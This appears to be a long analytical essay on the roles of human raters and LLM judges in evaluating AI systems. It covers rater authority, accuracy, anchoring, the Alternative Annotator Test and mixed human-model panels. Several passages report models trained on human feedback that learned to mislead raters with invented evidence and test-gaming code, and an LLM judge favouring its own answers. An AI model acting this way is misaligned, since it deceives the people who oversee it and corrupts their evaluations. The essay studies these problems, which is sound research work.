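Raters may know little about the role their judgements play. Katya, a writer on a Mercor project, didn't know who the client was, so she could hardly apply its views. Nobody had told her that she was making decisions on anyone's behalf, and she had to guess at her role. The client was probably paying for her knowledge of writing, which would make her judgements evidence rather than decisions.

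Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of its raters is inconsistent or doesn't match how it uses them. A company might announce that experts or the public decide how its system behaves while it continues to choose, coach and overrule them. Coyne considers this especially serious because it can make the company seem no longer responsible for harm. The InstructGPT paper does well by this standard because Ouyang and colleagues say openly that their own preferences shaped the system, and they don't claim that researchers, raters or customers are the right people to supply those preferences.

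### Matching the model to the task

Coyne mainly advises developers to stop asking raters for one overall verdict. Developers should instead separate the qualities they care about and choose a model of the raters' role for each, based on what makes an answer right. They should look for evidence about facts when the answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, and for evidence about a community's views when it depends on what that community believes or values. Where neither standard settles the question and reasonable people keep disagreeing, he recommends the extension or authority model.

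Three further considerations help to choose between those two. A company has some claim to decide how its own product talks, which favours extension. Extension also keeps responsibility clearly with the company. On the other side, it leaves decisions that affect many people to a few designers whom the public didn't choose. He applies these ideas to four tasks:

| Task | Example | Model | Reason |
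|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Should the system sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence | No objective answer, and the product belongs to the company |
| Factual accuracy | Is its answer about a medicine dose correct? | Evidence about facts | An objective answer that the designers are no better placed to know |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Evidence about a community's views | The answer depends on community standards |
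| Political controversy | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Authority | Refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy |

Because the designers know little about medicines, they have reason not to overrule a pharmacist, but their ignorance doesn't justify trusting a generalist who knows as little as they do. The election example also combines a factual question, who won, with a decision about whether the system should say so. If a developer separates the two, as Coyne recommends for other tasks, a representative group could tell the system to stay silent about the result but could not tell it to name the loser as the winner.

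Offensiveness raises the same difficulty. If a survey finds that a word offends 60% of people, the developer still has to decide whether 60% is enough to stop the system printing it. More evidence about the public's feelings can't determine that threshold, so the developer must either choose it or let somebody else choose.

Separate processes cost more to run and leave open how much each quality should count when, for example, a helpful answer is slightly harmful. Coyne replies that any single score already contains such a weighting, though usually an unstated one, and that developers can ask which of his three models should determine the weighting. The InstructGPT researchers set the priorities themselves, and set them differently for training and evaluation.

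### Can hired raters bind the company that hires them?

Raters answer to the designers, who set up the process. Coyne argues that raters can still have independent authority over the designers, because people with authority can delegate it, even to a body that then has authority over them. Governments, for example, create independent agencies to supervise their own work. Similarly, a developer could choose the questions and the voting rule and then not interfere with the answers.

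This shows that hired raters can have authority, but not that any particular group does. Raters aren't independent if a developer can drop them for an unwelcome answer, just as an agency isn't independent if the government can dismiss its officials for an unwelcome decision. Anthropic's raters were closer to independence than OpenAI's in 2022, since Anthropic did not remove workers for disagreeing with its researchers. But it never committed to following their judgement on how a released system should behave. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not decide this, and suggested that an independent organisation could collect preferences with a wider range of people involved.

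A further objection is that nobody elected the raters. Coyne answers that some philosophers would choose political representatives by lot, and that a group can represent a population without an election. He concedes that one randomly chosen person would have little claim to authority over everyone else, but he finds such a claim easier to accept from a representative group. He adds that representativeness is the group's only claim to authority, since nobody except the designers agreed to its role.

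The reply about elections therefore fails on Coyne's own terms when the pool of raters is not representative. Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as "clearly not representative" of the people who would use or be affected by the system. About three-quarters of the 19 raters who answered a survey were under 35. Of the 28 regular workers who answered Anthropic's survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. Adding more raters would not by itself make a pool representative. Visitors to Chatbot Arena decide for themselves whether to vote, so a million more voters could still differ from the public.

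Improving recruitment isn't simple either. According to Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. A developer under the same restriction might have to invite members of the public at random, and enough of them would have to accept.

The reply about delegation can hold even if the pool of raters isn't representative. A company could promise to follow the verdict of 40 contractors, much as two firms in a dispute agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The company's consent would give the contractors authority over it, but not over the system's users, who haven't consented. The company also couldn't claim that the public had decided.

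An unrepresentative pool of raters can also supply evidence. Raters answering questions of fact need knowledge more than they need to mirror the population. Coyne points out that a pool judging harm should be diverse, because people in different situations notice different dangers, but it need not match the population's proportions. A developer that wants to know what the public thinks still has to ask a representative sample, or find people who have shown they can predict the public's answers.

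## When do raters judge better than the model?

When a rater and a model disagree, it makes sense to side with the rater if she is more likely to be right. Researchers measure raters' accuracy by comparing their judgments with an answer key, or with the judgments of people who had more time or knowledge. Two early experiments of this kind found that paid raters often approved wrong answers that were well presented.

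### Confident answers and hurried raters

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly, and collected 1,500 outputs, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the outputs for errors. The researchers themselves then checked 300 examples for each type of error.

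The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed more of them in assertive answers. When the models answered cautiously, the crowdworkers reported more factual errors than usual, while the researchers found fewer. Separate groups of workers rated assertiveness and overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The main weakness is that the researchers who served as experts were the paper's authors and knew what they were testing for.

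In a related test, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question. Workers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although an irrelevant answer can be true. A poor overall impression seems to have affected judgements that should have been separate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the first task, 35 raters saw the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Raters earned more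 for correct verdicts.

| Task | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

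The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests raters tended to try, about 2.4 per program.

The set-up explains some of this. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the raters' habits, so it predictably learned to pass easy tests. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), far more than most people can read in three minutes, while people with no time limit produced the answer key. The experiment shows that hurried people lose their authority over a persuasive model, but it gives no reason to think that unhurried people would.

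### Answers that someone can check

Raters do very well when they can see the right answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and an LLM each compared 400 short answers with reference answers. Cohen's kappa was at least 0.93 between any two of the three. Agreement was lowest on a set of questions whose reference answers seem to have been ambiguous.

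A reference answer can also make up for missing expertise. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested models on questions about statutes, and two of its authors rated the outputs with access to the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their kappa was 0.88, and they judged that the task needed no specialised legal knowledge. An LLM judge matched human ratings on 88.3% of outputs. In most of the disagreements, the LLM judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was correct but short on detail.

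These raters, like the generalist with a dosing table, relied on whoever wrote the reference answer, so a developer loses little by having a model do the comparison instead.

Even trained people can get a technical question with a definite answer wrong when they have no reference answer. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that should hold when the program runs, for instance that a list is never empty. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases.

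Suppose half of the assertions in a batch are correct and the programmers accept or reject each one. They would accept 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. About 59% of the assertions they accepted would then be correct, only slightly better than the 50% they would get by accepting the whole batch.

Handing code review to a model doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that LLM reviewers often rejected correct programs for supposedly breaking requirements, and could also accept faulty ones. More detailed instructions sometimes led the reviewers to report faults that did not exist. For both people and models, running the code against demanding tests gives better evidence than reading it. A rater therefore has strong authority over a checkable answer only if she has checked it rather than just looked at it.

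### Answers that need an expert

Expert judgment is the usual standard for questions that no reference text can settle, such as whether a doctor's advice was sensible or whether a gap in a proof matters, but experts disagree with one another. When two physicians applied the same marking criteria to 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the medical test HealthBench, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.51. On 52 cases that overlap with the English original, LLM graders agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with each other, scoring about 0.67 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

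A model can score one medical task much as physicians do and differ widely from them on another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time on one set of cases, where physicians agreed with each other 77% of the time. On another set, Claude and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28–30% of the time, while Gemini did so 68% of the time. No model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks. Claude was the harshest grader on one task and the most lenient on another, so a developer couldn't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points.

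Results in law are similarly inconsistent. The LLM judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict, but in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) lawyers were the strictest graders, and the LLM judge was more lenient because it treated similar but distinct legal concepts as the same. A rater without legal training might easily make the same mistake.

In mathematics, LLM graders are better at ranking models than at marking individual proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions from 14 models. The models' average grades from the grader and the experts correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averages can hide mistakes on individual proofs, because wrongly failing one proof and wrongly passing another can cancel out. The paper recommends human verification wherever an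 individual grade has to be accurate.

*QEDBENCH* (2026) tested seven LLM graders on university-level proofs, and one of them approved nearly three-quarters of the proofs that experts had found logically flawed. Others, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4, graded much more harshly than the experts. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would need new expert grades to find out.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared how graduate assistants, undergraduate assistants and an LLM marked students' proofs. The two groups of assistants agreed on the quality of 87% of solutions, while the LLM agreed with each group on only 63–67%. The assistants often disagreed with each other because one of them had overlooked an error. When the LLM disagreed with them, it had often found a real error but penalized it more severely. Its lower agreement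 therefore doesn't show that it was worse at finding mistakes than the assistants, whose advantage was in judging how much a mistake mattered.

*EuroExec* (2026) covers expertise in business decisions, which is less formal, and draws on more than 4,000 hours of expert work on 413 questions. It concludes that no automatic measure yet matches human evaluation on such tasks. But its LLM judge ranked Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 in the same order as the experts did. The judge did exaggerate the differences, and the gap in rubric score between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 was 1.32 points for the judge and 0.73 for the experts.

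The argument for deferring to experts is therefore strongest for single cases, particularly when someone will act on the answer. To rank models, a developer can often use an LLM judge and reserve the experts for checking its judgments.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A model may even agree with experts more often than they agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of machine-written research reports. The LLM judge matched 68% of their individual verdicts, more often than two experts matched each other. With only ten pairs, the margin of error ran from 54% to 80%.

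Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a rule for deciding when a model may replace a rater. They recommend at least three raters and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test works as follows:

1. Leave one rater out and treat the remaining raters' labels as the standard.
2. For each item, calculate how well the left-out rater matches the others, and how well the model does. With categories such as "harmful" and "safe", this is the share of the others who chose the same label.
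3. Find the share of items on which the model matched the others at least as well as the rater did, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the rater's share, because the model is cheaper. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Use a significance test to decide whether the model's share is higher than the rater's reduced share. If it is, the model has beaten that rater.
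6. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 outputs as harmful or safe. All three agree on 70, and the model's label differs from theirs on 15 of those. On the other 30, one rater disagrees with the other two. The model's label matches the majority's on 12 outputs where Ana is the lone rater, 8 where Ben is and 2 where Chloe is. It matches the lone rater's label on the remaining 8.

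Take an output that Ana calls safe while Ben, Chloe and the model call it harmful. With Ana left out, the model matches both of the others and she matches neither, so the model does better. With Ben left out, Ana and Chloe are split. Ben and the model each match one of them, which is a tie. The totals are:

| Rater left out | Model closer to the others | Tie | Rater closer to the others | Model's share | Rater's share |
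|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 73 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Ben | 8 | 77 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Chloe | 2 | 83 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

If the three raters are experts, the allowance of 0.2 lowers their shares to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.78. The model's 0.85 is significantly higher than the first two, but not the third once the correction is applied, so the model beats two of the three raters and passes. With the 0.15 allowance for skilled raters, the model beats none of them on the same labels.

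So a model can pass even though every rater matched the others better than it did and it contradicted a unanimous panel of experts on 15 outputs. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most and tend to be the most reliable. That makes sense for a research project on a small budget but is harder to defend in medicine, where the harm from a wrong label may far outweigh the cost of an expert's time. Calderon and colleagues do say that the allowance should reflect how serious mistakes would be, and that high-stakes fields can require the model to beat more than half of the raters.

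When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models, almost every model failed on almost every dataset when it was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. At the recommended values, at least one of their six models passed on nine of ten datasets, though in some cases only with help such as worked examples. Results also varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, models could replace raters in judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

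### What passing the test assumes

The test has no answer key, so it uses the remaining raters' judgments instead. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all miss the same confidently stated falsehood, a model that catches it loses all three comparisons, while a model that also misses it ties all three. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always predicts the majority vote for categories and the raters' average for numerical scores.

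In *LEXam* (2025), a set of law exam questions, three legal experts and a group of LLM judges scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. *LEXam* left out each expert in turn and compared that expert's score and the LLMs' combined score with the average of the other two experts. With no allowance for the LLMs' lower cost, the combined score was closer to that average on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. This is good evidence that the LLMs could predict a typical expert score, but not that they understood the law better than the experts, because combining several scores removes some of the individual quirks that keep a single expert away from the average.

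Calderon and colleagues warn that weak raters make the test easier to pass, so they ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed. Lopsided scores can also make the results misleading. When people rated news summaries on one quality, they gave the top score 89% of the time. The only model to pass was Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave the top score very often, although its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with people's across the whole dataset.

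*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the original test's requirement that the same people label every item. The team includes all three researchers who created the original. The new version replaces one human label per item with the model's and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best instructions for each model. The researchers advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement for a model to preserve.

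### The case against letting models take over

If a developer uses one model to grade another, both may have the same blind spots. This problem, called circular grading, is most obvious when a model grades its own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges repeated comparisons that medical specialists had made between AI systems. They generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Its average rank correlation with the specialists was −0.2, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

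The bias can extend to machine-written work in general. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every LLM judge it tested underestimated the correctness of code written by people. The judges were also more likely to overrate code written by LLMs. This may be because human code looks less natural to a model. If so, using a judge from another company would not remove the bias.

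Grading against a reference answer seems to prevent much of a model's bias toward its own answers. In the study of 400 short answers, Gemini-2.5-Flash's agreement with one of the human raters (kappa) was 0.97 when grading its own answers and 0.98 when grading GPT-4o's. *JHealthBench-L*, which covers harder material, adds a safeguard by also reporting a model's rank under a second grader when the first grader comes from the same developer as the model.

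Pooling several judges didn't help in the clinical study. Average correlations with the specialists were 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.067 for a jury of models. Shared errors could explain the jury's low correlation, as could GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers, if that preference skewed the jury's ranking.

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection. Researchers usually defend LLM judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ones. That correlation supports the judges' validity, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure, only if the human scores are valid too. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that they often aren't, because researchers define criteria vaguely and raters interpret them differently.

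One example is SummEval, a widely used collection of human ratings of summaries. Its raters judged "fluency" by whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, and compared five summaries at a time on a five-point scale. Later studies checked LLM judges against these ratings but gave the judges different instructions. One used a three-point scale, and another didn't define fluency. A high correlation between the raters' and judges' scores would then show that two somewhat different measurements tend to rise together, but not what either one measures.

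This objection weakens the case for human raters too, since it starts from flaws in their judgements. It gives a developer no reason to prefer a hurried crowdworker to an LLM judge, but it does give a reason to keep some raters with a record of judgements that later proved right, which is the evidence Goldman favoured.

### Reactions of the people affected

The reactions of the people an answer concerns determine whether it hurts or reassures them. A model can predict those reactions but has no other way to know the answer's effect.

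Experts can miss how users react to a chatbot. One dataset that Calderon and colleagues used contains experts' ratings of the emotional support that chatbots offered to queer teenagers. The researchers tested whether each of six models could stand in for one of the experts. All six passed for sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities rated. Even a pass doesn't show whether teenagers felt supported, and a developer would have to ask them to find out.

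The test also works against minorities. Calderon and colleagues note that in judging hate speech, the one rater who notices an insult often belongs to an under-represented group. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, a model that sided with the majority beat the lone rater, while a model that sided with the lone rater could only tie. If a slur targets only Chloe, the model does better on the test by disagreeing with her. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their version while failing to match a smaller group. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires enough raters from each one and a record of who belongs to it.

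## What changes when raters check a machine's verdict instead of forming their own?

A rater is most useful as a check on a model when she judges independently. Many developers and researchers now show her the model's label first and ask her to approve or change it. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement "human-as-verifier" in *The Consensus Trap*, their review of 346 papers on annotation. It is appealing because the model does the tedious part and a person still sees the labels. How much her review adds depends on how far the model's label changes the one she would have given.

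### How a suggestion pulls a judgement

Anchoring happens when a suggestion that a rater has already seen draws her judgement towards it. Suppose a rater would give an answer 4 out of 10 if she read it alone, but an LLM judge's score of 8 is already on the screen. She starts from 8, looks for reasons to lower it, and stops at 6, where the score no longer seems clearly wrong. She has overruled the judge, but her score is halfway between its score and the one she would have given alone. Raters are also drawn towards the machine's verdict because approving a plausible label takes one click, while rejecting it means working out a better one. Approving whatever appears without checking it is called rubber-stamping.

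In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured how much an AI's rating influences people's verdicts by varying when they saw it. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain judged three criminal cases. In each case, the witness statements all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. Each case also came with a rating of the probability of guilt, high or low, which the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI system. The rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants confirmed or changed the rating and then gave their own verdict. The other half gave their own verdict before they saw the rating.

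In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating chose the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first. The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.29 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1.

The AI's good advice helped participants about as much as its bad advice hurt them. Among those who saw the AI's ratings first, 63% got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. If each participant's two verdicts were independent, the two groups' accuracy was about 79% and 59% per case, and their average accuracy over all three cases would be 65% and 62%.

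In a second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a guilt scale from 0 to 100, good advice no longer made a significant difference, but bad advice still did. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating gave an average score of 28, compared with 18 for people who hadn't. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 71 with the AI's rating and 80 without it. Each gap was about half a standard deviation.

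The computer scientist Laura Dietz overstates these experiments in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* when she cites them as evidence that showing the machine's answer first usually produces "blind agreement". Only 25 of the 150 people in the first experiment accepted the wrong rating, and Agudo and colleagues say they found no excessive compliance. But only 58 people changed it to the right verdict. The other 67 must have chosen the remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt, much like the rater who stopped at 6. A developer who counted only how often people overruled the machine would have thought those people were doing well.

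Judging before seeing the machine's rating protects only the first judgement from its influence. When people who had judged first then saw the machine's wrong rating, the share with the right verdict fell from 66% to 43%. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that a person should decide, a machine should offer a second opinion, and somebody else should settle any disagreement. A developer following this advice has to keep the person's original verdict, because any revised verdict also reflects the machine's rating.

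A machine's verdict can still help raters who have already formed their own. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw an algorithm's and then answered again. They were less accurate when they saw the algorithm's prediction first or never saw it.

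People who check a machine's verdicts may be no better at catching its large errors than its small ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitored an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they made an adjustment, they moved the worst estimates by an average of 9.6 points and the others by 11.3.

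### When the model's labels become the answer key

Anchoring causes another problem when developers score a model against labels it suggested and raters approved. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to mark which themes came up in quotes from community discussions. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The main set had 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, and five people labelled each quote under each condition.

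| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

The F1 score combines the share of correct labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose because the answer key had changed to match those labels more closely.

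GPT-4's suggestions made people more confident but no faster, though some of the added time may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. Without them, the majority identified "basing decisions on data" as a reason for getting vaccinated in four quotes, compared with 19 when the suggestions were shown in plain text.

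Schroeder and colleagues had no independent record of the correct themes. The unaided workers often disagreed, so GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes those workers missed. Even so, a researcher can't use labels that GPT-4 influenced to show that GPT-4 labels well. Measuring inter-rater agreement won't reveal the problem either, because people who see the same suggestion tend to agree more.

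Researchers can make the same mistake when they check an LLM judge. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), one expert scored 180 outputs on a form that already showed the judge's scores. The weighted kappa between the expert and the judge was 0.60. The paper calls this agreement substantial but concedes that anchoring probably inflated it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the judge's scores from its three raters, which takes almost no effort.

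When people have to see the AI's suggestion, a warning that it could be wrong may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* tested such a warning on non-experts doing a simulated medical task and found that it reduced the bias they picked up from the AI.

### When the rater has no help

A rater who can't see the model's verdict has to do the whole job herself. Dietz argues that people are bad at summing up a long answer to a complicated question in a single number. Suppose a rater scores a five-page report on the avocado trade 6 out of 10. She may have marked it down for a wrong export figure or for ignoring the trade's effects on Mexico, but the developer sees only the 6. Another rater, who never checked the export figure, gives it 8. Dietz calls this "black-box labelling", because the score is hard to produce and hard to interpret. She makes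 an exception for the highly paid assessors that NIST, the American standards institute, hires for its tests of search systems.

The rater's standards can also change as she works. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that drafts automatic checks for a model's outputs and keeps the ones that best match a user's own grades. They studied people using it and noticed what they call criteria drift. Users needed criteria in order to grade, but grading was also how they worked out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs users had seen.

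For example, a rater passes twenty product descriptions and then reads one that quotes an invented customer. She fails it, and from then on she fails any description with invented praise, although two that she passed earlier also contained it. Her labels now follow two different rules, so a developer who tunes an LLM judge to match all of them is fitting it to a mix of rules that nobody holds.

Dietz treats drift as making benchmarks unreliable, but the rater's later standard is probably better, since she has learned something about how the model fails. She could fix the inconsistency by going back over the first twenty descriptions. Drift is a bigger problem for developers who write the full criteria before anyone has read the outputs, because those criteria are likely to miss whatever nobody expected.

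### Marking what matters before the model helps

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes a third arrangement. An expert decides what a good answer should contain, and an LLM looks for it in every system's response. Dietz calls each piece of information a "nugget". Researchers have scored search systems with nuggets for two decades, but people used to do the matching by hand, which was expensive. In Dietz's example, the systems have written about the avocado trade:

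1. The expert reads their responses in random order, without the systems' real names. She highlights the words "The industry in Mexico has attracted criminal groups and law-enforcement issues" and adds a note, "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity".
2. She decides whether this is something a response must have, should have or should avoid.
3. She clicks "Canonicalize". The LLM turns the highlighted words, her note and the task description into a single question, which asks how growing world demand for avocados has contributed to crime and policing problems in Mexico. She can edit the wording.
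4. She clicks "Check Impact". The LLM searches all the responses for passages that answer the question and grades the matches from 1 to 5. A system called "maple" gets a 4, and the screen shows a passage from its response linking criminal groups to avocado production. If the question matches too much or too little, she rewrites it.
5. When she has a full set of nuggets, she looks at how the systems rank. She can change the weight of each category or see the effect of one nugget alone.

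The expert says what matters before the LLM offers anything, so there is no LLM verdict to anchor her. Each nugget traces back to something she highlighted, wrote, sorted or edited. If a system scores badly, a developer can see which nuggets it missed, which a score of 6 out of 10 would not show. Checking the impact early should also reveal some changes in her standards before she has graded a whole test set.

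The LLM's wording can still anchor her judgment somewhat. Her note mentions the popularity of avocados, while the LLM's question refers to rising global demand. The difference is small, but she is now approving a model's wording and may let a larger change through. She also has to judge the matches. The part of maple's passage shown on the screen links criminal groups to avocados but doesn't say that growing demand attracted them, so she might not think it deserves a 4.

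Highlighting doesn't help the rater notice a fact that every system left out, so she would have to think of it herself. If she keeps changing the weights until the ranking matches her overall impression, that impression again determines the result.

Dietz presents a prototype but reports no controlled test of it. For a fair test, researchers could plant errors in a set of responses, give the responses to comparable experts under each of the three arrangements, and measure how many errors each group caught and how long it took.

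### Raters who secretly use a model

A developer can't control what a rater looks at on another screen. Mercor says it has caught contractors using AI, but the number caught is a poor guide to how many do it, because a chatbot's critique that a contractor has reworded is hard to tell from one she wrote herself.

The usual checks can reward a rater for copying the model's verdicts. In the earlier example, a rater is right on 90 of 100 answers, a model is right on 80, and they agree on 74. If the rater secretly copies the model's verdict on a random fifth of the answers, their agreement rises to about 79, while her expected accuracy falls to 88. A developer who uses her labels to test the same model as a judge will think it has improved. Comparing her labels with gold labels won't expose the copying where the model's verdict is right.

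### Panels of people and models

Some researchers now openly include models among the raters who check an LLM judge. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained models to describe habits they had picked up in earlier training, such as switching to French when a prompt contains a particular marker. LLM judges decided whether the descriptions were right. Six raters then checked samples of the judges' work: the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of them saw the judges' verdicts or knew which of two competing methods had produced a description.

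On the main question, whether a description matched the real habit, the judge agreed with the first author at a kappa of 0.61, with Opus 5 at 0.56, with Sol at 0.41 and with the volunteers' majority at 0.31. The judge accepted about 25% more descriptions than the human majority did. The first author and the two models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the judge, which Kutsyk and Zieliński take as a sign that the judge made systematic errors. The volunteers may have understood the task less well or been less inclined to read it as the first author did.

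To correct their results, Kutsyk and Zieliński gave every vote the same weight. Two of the six raters were models, and they had more than a third of the influence because the volunteers rated only some of the samples. One check covered descriptions that the judge had already accepted and classed as broad. The human raters said that 36% of these did not describe the habit at all, while the models said so of 14%. The pooled figure was 23%, with 72 of the 122 judgements coming from the models.

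In the main comparison, the size of the new method's advantage also depended on whose votes counted. The older method invented false habits 2.0 times as often as the new one by the judge's count, 1.6 times as often by the two models' and 1.3 times as often by the volunteers'. Kutsyk and Zieliński report all of these figures, so readers can see the difference.

Models can look like good panel members because they agree with each other about as closely as people do, but that agreement may come from shared blind spots. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people rated 200 responses with an average correlation of 0.77 between them, and three LLM judges reached 0.79. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's but only 0.44 against those of unaided people.

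Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, show how high agreement can hide the fact that a rater is approving labels without judging them. They used BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be acceptable and the other is not. About 20 crowdworkers had judged each of 348 pairs, and for 19 pairs no more than half of them chose the intended sentence. A rater who approved every label would therefore agree with the majority about 95% of the time.

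Three LLMs that chose between the sentences agreed with the majority 94–95% of the time, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the pairs whose labels people had not supported, while a single person caught 47%. That sample had only nineteen pairs, and the gap was much narrower on a larger French test, where the LLMs caught 38–46% and a single person caught 50%. If such models joined a panel, they would mostly add votes for the existing labels, and a person who spotted a bad label would be outvoted more often.

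People on a panel that includes models can still form their own view before seeing anyone else's, but their verdict now stands only if enough of the other panelists share it. This is defensible when raters provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a sentence describes switching to French, because a model's evidence may be as good as a volunteer's. It makes little sense when the question is how people react to an insult, because a model can only predict their reaction. A developer who wants people to make the final decision can commit to the human majority before counting the votes, and use the models' disagreements to choose which answers people should reread.

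## What should be done when raters disagree?

If four of ten raters call an output harmful and six call it safe, a majority vote labels it safe. The vote doesn't show why the four dissented. They may have been careless, or they may have recognised an insult that the other six missed.

When raters disagree, one view is that the output has a true label that raters sometimes get wrong, so the developer has to estimate it from their conflicting answers. Another view is that the disagreement is itself information, either about an ambiguous output or about people who see it differently. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty took this second view in a 2015 article, "Truth Is a Lie". Each view fits some disagreements, and a developer usually has to work out which one applies.

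### Estimating a hidden label

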